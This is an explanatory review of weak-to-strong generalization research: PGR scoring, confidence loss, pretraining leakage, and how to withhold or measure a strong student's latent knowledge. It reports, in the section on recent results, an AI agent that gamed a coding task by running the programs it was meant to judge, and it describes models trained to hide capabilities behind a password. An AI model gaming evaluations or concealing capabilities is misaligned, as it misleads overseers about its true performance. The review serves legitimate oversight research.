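# Withholding target knowledge from strong students in weak-to-strong experiments

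## What is a weak-to-strong experiment, and what may the student already know?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, machine learning researchers train a capable model on the answers of a less capable one, some of them wrong, and then measure whether the capable model ends up better than the model that supervised it. The aim is to study, at small scale, a problem that will arise if AI systems become better than people at some task. People will still have to train those systems, and their answers will contain mistakes those people cannot see.

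Developers currently steer language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) point out that if an assistant wrote a million lines of very complicated code, human raters could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user asked for or was safe to run.

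Something close to this is now happening in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and found it unintelligible. Computer checking helps only partly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared an earlier OpenAI proof with its machine-checked version and found that the two do not match, though Hansen thinks the checked version does contain a solution.

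If humans cannot check a superhuman system's answers, they also cannot score an experiment on supervising it. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the humans and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can score the result.

### The three steps

The original work used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text; finetuning is a short further stage on a narrower task. On language tasks the experiment ran like this:

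1. The researchers split a dataset in half and finetuned a small model on the first half, with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the second half. Its answers, the weak labels, were probabilities and not plain yes or no. The researchers finetuned a large model on them, and this is the strong student.
3. They finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues treat as a measure of everything the large model knows about the task.

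Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other areas. One was SciQ, a set of science exam questions from *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017). In a typical item, the question is which kind of organism people use to make cheese and yogurt, and the options are mesophilic organisms, protozoa, gymnosperms and viruses. Burns and colleagues converted every dataset to yes-or-no form, so the model received a question with one candidate answer and had to predict whether that answer was correct. They balanced the classes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

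The usual score for the outcome is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test items right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 82%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR is 1 if the student reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's wrong labels, and 0 if it only matches the supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open-source models, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

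PGR is sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the supervisor and the ceiling are close. If the supervisor is at 88% and the ceiling at 90%, one extra point of student accuracy raises PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't show where the student's extra accuracy came from.

### What the experiments found

On the language tasks, plain finetuning on labels from a supervisor at roughly GPT-2's level typically let a GPT-4 student recover about half of the gap. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often, even though larger models have more capacity to copy errors.

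They then tried a different training objective, the confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answer. In effect the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, the weight α rose to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. At that weight, if the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being correct and the student leans towards "correct", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student away from the supervisor's answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), placed the GPT-4 student somewhere between the company's older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students,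 the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It also depends heavily on what the student learned in pretraining, since the student's own answers make up most of the target.

Results were weaker in chess, where the task was to predict the best move in a puzzle. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero. It could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Results improved when the increase in size was split into several small steps, with each model labelling data for the next size up.

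Students did worst at reward modeling, the task closest to the practical problem. A reward model predicts which of two responses a human rater would prefer, and RLHF uses it to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the responses, without the ratings, raised this by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

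The basic effect also appears outside OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It used 25 datasets, made up of those from Burns and colleagues, with SciQ in two versions, plus two more. On four of them, supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on all 21 others. The group's attempts to improve on these results mostly failed. The confidence loss beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the advantage was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at these model sizes.

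Researchers still use the set-up, and scores have risen. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used human preferences between chat responses, a task similar to the reward-modelling one. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training.

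One reason to read the 0.97 cautiously is that the agents could submit unlimited ideas to a server that scored them against correct labels. Nobody supervising a superhuman model would have such a server. Another reason is that, on the coding task, one agent found it could run the programs it was meant to judge and read off the right answer without the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries.

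### Why a student might beat its supervisor

It isn't obvious that this should work, because training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, and with unlimited data the best way to match them is to reproduce the supervisor's errors too. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this imitation when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's true accuracy often rose at first and then dropped as training went on. When they deliberately made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's label into every prompt, average PGR under plain finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

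They expect gains anyway because they distinguish teaching, which gives a model a skill it lacks, from elicitation, which gets a model to use something it has already learned. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only has to indicate, with a lot of noise, what the student should report from the many things it knows about the code, without explaining what good code is.

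EleutherAI describes the same idea in terms of prior belief. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student has a strong prior towards the truth because pretraining has made the true concept easy to pick out, a property Burns and colleagues call salience. With limited training data, this prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

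Theorists have since put this assumption into mathematical form. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student has a hard, general skill from pretraining and learns an easier, task-specific one from the supervisor's imperfect labels, but too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard skill. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for two-layer networks that a student can find the right feature through weak labels and keep its other abilities. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call pretraining the essential prerequisite. These proofs about simplified networks show that the elicitation account is coherent, but they don't establish whether it describes GPT-4 on science questions.

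### Pretraining leakage

If the student gains by drawing on what it already knows, how it learned this matters a great deal. Burns and colleagues identified a problem in their own experiments that they named pretraining leakage. Their models had learned from human text, which contains human answers to the test tasks or to close variants of them. For example, they thought it highly likely that the GPT-4 family had encountered questions similar to those in SciQ, a science question dataset, during pretraining, at least implicitly.

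How SciQ was made leaves little doubt about this. Welbl and colleagues collected 28 Creative Commons science textbooks from the web, then paid crowd workers to choose a paragraph and write a question that the paragraph answers. The answers to the resulting 13,679 questions are therefore almost certain to appear in free online textbooks. The cheese question comes with a passage on mesophiles that mentions cheese and yogurt. A large model that was trained on this passage does not need a weak supervisor to teach it the fact. The weak labels can still teach it the form of the task, which is to label true pairings 1 and false ones 0.

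Chess is a milder case. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models had trained on a lot of good chess. But the data recorded the moves people played, while solving the puzzles requires finding the best move.

For superhuman tasks there will be no textbook, because no human will have worked out the answers. A superhuman model might get its knowledge from self-supervised learning, meaning learning from raw data without labels for the task, or from reinforcement learning. The knowledge would then be latent: the model could use it, but no text in its training would ever have shown a person using it. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit, and say that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Apart from one small image experiment, whose students had seen no classification labels in pretraining, they left the question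 to later work. (They had a second worry that points the same way, which is that future models may be far better at imitating human errors than today's large models are at imitating small ones.)

The usual explanation of the gains is that pretraining gave the student knowledge that its supervisor lacks. The main doubt about them arises from the same knowledge, because on public benchmarks some of it consists of human answers. A PGR of 0.5 on SciQ would fit equally well with a student that has a good grasp of biology or one that has read pages containing the answers, such as the page about yogurt.

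EleutherAI's replication cannot separate the two, since it used the same public datasets. Wen and colleagues took precautions, and say that memorised pretraining data alone cannot solve their tasks. That helps, but a student that cannot recall a single test item may still have been trained on thousands of human judgements of the same kind.

To see how much of the gain remains without human answers, researchers have to keep those answers from the student and still have a student capable enough to be worth supervising. They can train the student without labels for the task, or from scratch. They can also invent a task that no existing text describes, or ask about facts more recent than anything in the student's training data. Or they can remove the relevant knowledge from a student that already has it, then start the weak supervision.

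## What exactly has to be withheld?

Each of these methods takes something away from the student, but they don't all take away the same thing. A model that has to find the best move in a chess puzzle could draw on at least three things from its pretraining:

- the answers, meaning text in which somebody gives the winning move for this position or a close variant of it;
- the concept of a good move, which the model could pick up from thousands of games between strong players;
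- general skills, such as keeping track of the pieces and knowing which moves are legal, from which a model could build the concept of a good move.

If a researcher deletes only the puzzle solutions from the pretraining text, the student still has a concept of a good move. The weak labels only have to indicate that it should report good moves, and it can find them itself. If the student then beats its supervisor, the labels have elicited what it had already learned in pretraining.

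Now suppose the researcher also deletes the strong players' games and leaves only games in which both sides made random legal moves. The student can follow a game, but nothing in its training gave it a reason to tell good moves from bad ones. It now has to learn the difference from the weak labels. It can beat its supervisor only if it uses those flawed labels and its own skills to form a better idea of what makes a move good than its supervisor has.

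If the researcher removes all of the student's knowledge of chess, a position is just a string of letters to the student, and it would have to learn the game from the weak labels.

In practice, these grades of withholding overlap. A large collection of games may contain the puzzle positions, so some answers may remain unless the games are removed too. Unlabelled text can also leak answers. In their reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues did extra training on unrated responses, some of which could have come from humans or stronger models. They acknowledge that this might leak information in much the same way as pretraining does.

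### Absent knowledge and latent knowledge

Leaked answers can make the results too optimistic, but withholding all relevant knowledge to get the most cautious estimate would change what the experiment tests. Burns and colleagues expect a superhuman model's knowledge to be latent rather than absent. A student with no relevant knowledge has nothing to elicit, so the experiment would instead test learning from noisy labels, which is an older and different problem.

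A student can do well on that problem without any prior knowledge. Suppose the weak labels are wrong on a random fraction e of the items, with e below one half. A rule that is always right agrees with the labels on 1 − e of the items. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of the items agrees with them on

(1 − d)(1 − e) + d × e = (1 − e) − d(1 − 2e)

which is always lower. With enough labels, then, the rule that fits them best is the correct one, and a student that starts from nothing can find it as long as it is able to represent it. If the labels are 70% accurate, averaging out the mistakes could in principle take the student to 100%.

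Real supervisors make systematic mistakes, which a blank student with enough data should learn to copy. Burns and colleagues tested both systematic and random mistakes on the SciQ science questions. Their student was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a fixed model's internal activations. In one version, the supervisor was a probe that used only some of the same activations, so the student could reproduce all of its mistakes. The student barely improved on the supervisor. In the other version, the researchers changed only the pattern of errors, flipping correct labels at random until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student, with the same knowledge as before, then scored well above the accuracy of its labels.

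A gain by a blank student would therefore mostly show that the supervisor's mistakes happened to average out. We would also learn little from a failure, since nobody claims that weak labels can elicit knowledge the student doesn't have.

A better experiment removes stated answers from the pretraining text but keeps the facts needed to infer them. Suppose the text includes, in separate places, the facts that a certain reaction gives off chlorine and that damp chlorine corrodes steel, but never the conclusion that the reaction is unsafe in a damp steel tank. A student that has learned both facts has latent knowledge about the tank. A supervisor that has learned only one of them will get some questions about tanks wrong. The researcher can then see whether the student gives the answer it could infer or the one its supervisor would give.

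This comes closer to the position of a superhuman model, which would have read a lot of chemistry and could reach conclusions that no chemist has written down. But the researcher has to decide where to stop deleting. Leaving in a story about somebody's ruined tank leaks the answer, while deleting the answer's whole forget-closure, meaning every paraphrase and chain of reasoning that leads to it, leaves the student without the knowledge again.

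This experiment also can't cover concepts that humans haven't named or written about, because corrosion has a name and a large literature. A superhuman model might rely on such concepts, especially if it learned them by reinforcement learning, and a student trained on human text is a poor stand-in for that model. This limitation may matter less for some of the tasks developers care about. People have written a great deal about what makes code safe, though not about the particular million lines a future model will produce.

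### The shrinking ceiling

Withholding knowledge lowers the strong ceiling along with the student's score. This brings the ceiling closer to the supervisor, where PGR is least reliable. All the figures in this table are invented:

| What the researcher withholds | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 78 | 90 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Answers | 60 | 68 | 80 | 8 | 0.4 |
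| Answers and skills | 60 | 60.5 | 61 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The student without skills had a higher PGR than the student that lost only the answers, but it gained only half a point. If scores vary by a point from run to run, it could just as easily have scored 59.5, for a PGR of −0.5, or 61.5, for a PGR of 1.5. If the ceiling had been 60, PGR would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

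Measured accuracy is often off by one percentage point. For a model that gets about 60% of yes-or-no questions right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of test questions. Reducing this to one point takes 2,400 questions, and that doesn't count the differences between training runs.

The row with only the answers withheld is also easy to misread. PGR fell by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, while the gain fell by more than half, from 18 points to 8. PGR is only a share of the available improvement, while the gain measures the benefit of having a strong student. If the student had scored 72 instead of 68, PGR would have stayed at 0.6, but the gain would still have dropped from 18 points to 12. A reader who looked only at PGR would then conclude that the leaked answers had made no difference, so an experiment of this kind has to report all three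 accuracies.

### The ceiling run also teaches

The ceiling measures everything the strong model knows only if the correct labels bring out knowledge without adding any, and they can add quite a lot. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers finetuned language models on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary in which every term has an identifier code. The models learned every code of which they already had latent knowledge, and had stopped improving on these by the tenth pass through the data. They also learned 60% of the other codes, and were still learning new ones up to the twentieth pass.

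The model saw those codes in training, whereas a ceiling model is scored on new questions, where memorised pairs don't help. But correct labels can also teach a rule that carries over to new questions, and a student that starts with little knowledge has more left to learn. Suppose, in another invented case, that the supervisor scores 60 and the student 63. If the researcher trains the ceiling model on 500 correct labels and it reaches 64, PGR is 0.75. If 50,000 correct labels bring it to 80, PGR is 0.15, even though the student is the same. The comparison is fair if the ceiling model trains on the same questions as the student, so that only the correctness of the labels differs.

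More labels don't always raise the ceiling, either. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) finetuned five language models to answer questions without looking anything up. Scores improved as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240, then generally fell with more examples, often by a significant amount. A ceiling that is too low inflates the student's PGR. If too much finetuning had reduced the ceiling in the table's first row from 90 to 84, PGR would have risen from 0.6 to 0.75.

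The training method also matters. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the strong model on correct labels and got an average accuracy of 82% with finetuning but only 72% with a linear probe. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Even flawed supervision had changed the model's activations so that a probe could recover the correct answers more easily. Since there isn't one figure for what a model knows about a task, a researcher who withholds knowledge has to use the same method for every ceiling.

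### Measuring elicitation against teaching

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers some ways to estimate how much of a strong student's ceiling performance comes from teaching, mostly by measuring how much a model has to learn before it performs well.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the bits. Each time the model meets a new training label, they record its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that label. The loss is high when the label was a surprise. After training, they measure the average loss of the finished model on test questions. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of the differences:

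EDL = Σ (loss on each training label before the model trains on it − final test loss)

Another way to understand EDL is to imagine sending the labels to a colleague who has a copy of the model and trains it as the labels arrive. Labels that the model already predicts well take few bits to send. EDL is the total number of bits sent, minus the bits needed to send the same number of new labels using the finished model.

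An invented example shows why this separates the two cases. Two models start at chance on a yes-or-no task, a loss of 1 bit per label, and after 2,000 labels both have a test loss of 0.3 bits. One stays at chance for 20 labels and then drops straight to 0.3, because training only had to select which of its existing abilities to use. Its EDL is 20 × 0.7 = 14 bits. The other improves steadily over all 2,000 labels, so its loss averages 0.35 bits above the final 0.3 and its EDL is 700 bits. The two models would have matching accuracy both before and after training.

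As the dataset grows, EDL per example falls steadily when finetuning elicits a capability, but may rise at first when finetuning teaches one, since the model may need to see many separate pieces of the task before it can generalise. Learning the answer format can obscure this difference early on, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A companion study tested the distinction directly. Researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. This is good evidence that the measure tracks prior knowledge, because the researchers controlled whether the model had that knowledge. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero,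 as it should when there is nothing to learn.

*Bits That Count* reports similar results for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited a large part of a model's best performance, provided the model already had the capability.

Another approach measures how much of the model has to change. Burns and colleagues suggested that eliciting a salient concept should not require large changes to the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This gap differs from the one in PGR because no weak supervisor is involved. The experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models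 via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) treat fast learning as similar evidence. If a model quickly learns a behaviour when only a small fraction of its parameters can change, the behaviour was probably there already. The results depended critically on the size of that fraction.

None of this transfers directly to a student that trains on weak labels, because EDL assumes that the training and test labels come from the same source. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student trains on flawed labels and is scored on correct ones. The ceiling run meets the assumption, so it is the natural place to use EDL. A ceiling run that reaches high accuracy after absorbing very few bits suggests latent knowledge that weak labels might also bring out. If it needs many bits, the student largely learned the task during the ceiling run, and a low PGR is weak evidence about elicitation. No universal cut-off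 separates few bits from many, because EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, so researchers would have to compare students under identical training settings.

### Conditions for a valid test

Some of the conditions for such an experiment predate weak-to-strong research. Burns and colleagues note that their set-up resembles sandwiching, a proposal they credit to Cotra (2021) and Bowman (2022). In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a model that is better at some task than non-experts but worse than experts. For example, people who speak only French might try to train a model to translate into English, while bilingual speakers judge the result but give no other help.

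The requirements in early discussion of the proposal were a trustworthy score, a model able to outperform the people training it, and room for improvement over simple methods. Those methods were supposed to fall short mainly because they trained the model towards the wrong thing, not because it lacked the ability. This distinction is close to the one between latent and absent knowledge.

Bowman's variant, artificial sandwiching, replaces the non-experts with a deliberately weakened language model, which cuts the time for an experiment from weeks to hours. But he noted that if the two models differ only in capability, the weaker one should prompt the stronger one to do the task, which leaves no supervision to study. The same problem affects any weak-to-strong task that the student can already do when prompted.

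Together with the problems of the shrinking ceiling, this gives four checks for an experiment that withholds knowledge:

1. Before any weak training, the student should score near chance when researchers simply prompt it, both with and without a few worked examples. The original benchmarks would often fail this check. For the largest models, prompting with five correct examples was competitive with finetuning on many tasks, and Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps finetuning.

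2. The supervisor should score clearly above chance. If its labels are right only half the time on a balanced yes-or-no task, they carry no information about the truth. In the formula for random errors, 1 − 2e becomes zero, and every rule fits the labels equally well.

3. The ceiling should be well above the supervisor, with the same questions and the same training method as the student. "Well above" depends on the noise. To keep a one-point error in the student's score from moving PGR by more than 0.1, the gap has to be at least 10 points.

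4. There should be a matched control, meaning a second student of the same size and with the same amount of training, but with the knowledge left in. It needs its own ceiling.

A near-chance score in the first check is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before finetuning. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built extreme cases of latent capability by training language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Finetuning worked best, few-shot prompting worked reasonably well, and steering the model's activations was ineffective. Prompting can therefore show that a student has the answers, but a researcher who wants to show that it lacks them also needs to try finetuning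 and watch how quickly the capability returns.

The check also has to be repeated for each student, because a question that is safe to use with one may have leaked to another. In the experiments with medical codes, the same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another.

The matched control matters most and costs the most, particularly if it means pretraining two large models. Without it, a low score could mean either that the student had relied on leaked answers or that removing them damaged the student in some unrelated way. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution on a smaller scale. When an extra round of training improved their reward-modelling students, they gave the ceiling models the same round before calculating PGR.

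Both students should also learn from the same weak labels, not just labels of equal accuracy. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with identical error rates, for example by flipping the labels of the longest questions or of random ones, and found that student performance varied widely from set to set. If the two students had different supervisors, a difference in their gains could come from the pattern of mistakes in the labels rather than from what either student knew.

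## How much of the gain comes from what the student already knew?

Even ordinary weak-to-strong experiments, which withhold no knowledge from the student, can show which questions it gains on. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. They paired each of four weak supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three strong students (7 to 9 billion). Training all 12 pairs on every task took 180 runs, all with the confidence loss.

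Before any weak supervision, the strong models answered 75.1% of the test questions correctly on average, with only a simple classifier trained on top. The weak supervisors averaged 79.2%. The strong models averaged 82.5% after training on weak labels and 86.3% when finetuned on correct labels instead. Based on these averages, weak-label training recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisors and the models finetuned on correct labels. That is a PGR of 0.46, close to the half of the gap that GPT-4 recovered under plain finetuning.

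### Four kinds of test question

Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor had answered correctly, and whether the strong model finetuned on correct labels (the ceiling model) had. They then measured the student's accuracy on each group. The shares in this table are estimates from the average accuracies:

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of questions | Student's accuracy |
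|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

On questions that both models answered correctly, the student was nearly always right too. These questions don't show whether the student learned the answers from the weak labels or already had them from pretraining.

Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and their supervisor got wrong. A student that copied its supervisor would have missed all of these questions, and Goel and colleagues attribute the correct answers to elicitation.

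The supervisor answered some questions correctly that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students got 42.2% of these questions right, which suggests that they learned something from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues use the term "complementary knowledge" for what the smaller model has learned and the larger one hasn't.

The 12% on questions that both models got wrong is probably noise. When the researchers finetuned a model on a different random half of the correct labels, about 11% of its predictions flipped, and on a yes-or-no question, flipping a wrong answer makes it right. Flips probably also account for some of the correct answers in the two middle rows. Flips may be more common there, because models are more likely to disagree on questions where they are unsure.

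These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the gain is elicitation. Out of 1,000 test questions, the student gets about 85 right that its supervisor got wrong. The ceiling model could answer about 72 of those, and the other 13 are probably flips. The student also gets about 40 questions wrong that its supervisor got right. (The net gain of 45 is higher than the measured 33 because the accuracies in the table are averages over tasks whose groups differ in size.) So most of the questions the student gains over its supervisor are ones the strong model could answer anyway when trained on correct labels.

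The supervisor already answered these questions correctly, so complementary knowledge can keep the student from falling behind but can't raise the student above the supervisor. It does matter when the comparison is with the untrained student, as it is in most of the paper. Complementary knowledge also means that the strong ceiling isn't a true upper limit, because always picking the better of the supervisor's answer and the ceiling model's would score 89.2%, about three points above the ceiling.

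Students behaved differently on the questions they had trained on, correctly answering 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right and 59% of those that only the supervisor got right. They had learned many of the supervisor's answers, right and wrong, but on new questions they went back to answers closer to the ceiling model's.

The second row may include more than elicitation. The ceiling model had trained on about 5,000 correct labels, which can add knowledge as well as elicit it. A student can also recover some correct answers by averaging out a supervisor's mistakes, if those mistakes follow no pattern it can learn. Where the student did draw on pretraining, the table can't show whether it used understanding or leaked answers, since SciQ was one of the 15 tasks.

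### Similar models gain less

Gains varied a lot between tasks, and Goel and colleagues found that they could predict them fairly well from how similar the supervisor and the untrained student were. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would have by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer instead of just their top choices.

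Students improved most on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student reduced it to −0.35, though it remained statistically significant.

The gain in this analysis is the improvement over the untrained student, so it includes whatever the supervisor taught. The correlation is therefore compatible with the finding that improvements over the supervisor come mostly from elicitation. The correlation also mainly reflects differences between tasks, because similarity varied little between pairs of models on any one task. Tasks on which models differ more could be easier to improve on for some other reason. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require a way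 to make two models less similar without making either one worse.

The researchers also tested three other supervisors but excluded them from the analysis because they were less accurate than the untrained students on some tasks, and training on their labels made the students worse. The averages therefore cover only supervisors whose labels could improve the students. People supervising a superhuman model may be more like the excluded supervisors, less accurate than the model they are trying to train.

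### How easily the knowledge comes out

If the student already has the knowledge, it shouldn't take much to bring it out. Burns and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The first test used prompting on seven of their language tasks. Most model sizes did poorly, and only the largest models, given five correct examples in the prompt, could rival finetuning. Five examples are far too few to teach a model science or commonsense reasoning, so the largest models must already have had nearly all the knowledge they needed.

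Replacing the five correct answers with the weak supervisor's answers lowered accuracy, so even these models were sensitive to wrong labels in a prompt. The largest students prompted this way still did as well as or better than students given plain finetuning on weak labels, though finetuning with the confidence loss usually did better than both.

Burns and colleagues suspected that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, but they didn't test this. A language model predicts likely text, so if it has read many forum posts that answer science questions, a question in the same form elicits the answer. If their suspicion is right, removing the answers from pretraining should lower prompted accuracy more than finetuned accuracy.

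In their second test, the extra round of training on unrated responses raised PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 percentage points. The idea came from earlier work in which a model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without any sentiment labels. When the researchers also used correct labels to stop training at the best moment, which no real supervisor could do, PGR reached 30 to 40%.

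A student can gain from text without labels. The simplest explanation is that the text made the relevant concept more salient, though leakage from the responses could also have contributed.

In the third test, finetuning the model on weak labels raised the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels from 72% to 78%. This was clearly higher than the accuracy of students finetuned on weak labels alone. So after weak training, the student's activations held more accurate information than its answers showed.

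The supervisor couldn't have used that information, because training the probe required correct labels. It is also unclear how much of the probe's improvement came from existing knowledge becoming easier to read and how much came from the student learning from the weak labels, many of which were right. Probing checkpoints saved during pretraining avoids this ambiguity, because the student has not yet been trained on any weak labels.

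### Training on the student's own answers

Several methods for improving weak-to-strong results work by giving the student's existing beliefs more influence. The confidence loss is the clearest example. Once the weight on the student's own answer reaches 0.75, the training target is at least 0.75 for any statement the student rates as probably correct, and at most 0.25 for any other. A weak label can move the target within those ranges, but it can't directly reverse the student's answer. The supervisor has most of its influence early in training, while the weight is still rising.

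The confidence loss works well if the student's answers are mostly right by the time the loss starts to reinforce them. Burns and colleagues found that it made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked raised PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

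A student with no knowledge of the task would have only the answers it had just learned from its supervisor. The confidence loss would then reinforce those answers, including the wrong ones.

Label refinement uses the student's knowledge before finetuning starts. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025), Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues put some of the weak supervisor's answers into a prompt as examples, ask the strong model a new question, and record its answer. They do this for every training question, then finetune the strong model on the recorded answers.

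In one experiment, weak models taught GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with other pirate answers in its prompt, replied in the same style but correctly named Paul Newman, a fact it had learned in pretraining.

The theory behind the method makes the same division. It treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and assumes that the one the supervisor wants is already among them. The examples in the prompt only help the model work out which it is. The error from picking a wrong concept is at most about

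(weight of the wrong concept / weight of the right one) × e^(−nρ)

summed over all the wrong concepts. The weights are how strongly the model favours each concept before it gets any examples, n is the number of examples, and ρ is larger for better supervisors. If the right concept were 1,000 times less prominent in the model, the prompt would need about 6.9/ρ more examples for the same guarantee, or 69 more at an invented ρ of 0.1. If the right concept had no weight at all, no number of examples would be enough. The guarantee covers knowledge that is hard to bring out, but not knowledge that the student lacks.

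The experiments also show that a student can learn too little from its supervisor if it relies too much on its own answers. The researchers couldn't change the training objective of OpenAI's models, so they imitated the confidence loss by giving GPT-4o-mini two answers to each training question, one from the weak model and one of its own. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, on questions from a truthfulness benchmark, the student then scored 7.92 out of 10 for content but only 2.38 for pirate style. Refinement scored 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style. The student's own answers protected it from the supervisor's errors but also kept it from learning most of the pirate style.

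On mathematics problems, plain finetuning on weak labels often made GPT-3.5 worse, while refined labels made it better. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined labels. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. PGR doesn't require this, because it only compares the student with its supervisor. A student that scored 85% when prompted and 80% after training with a 70% supervisor would have a positive PGR even though the supervision had harmed it. Goel and colleagues' students pass this stricter test on average, scoring 82.5% with weak supervision and 75.1% without it, though only after the researchers excluded the supervisors that made students worse.

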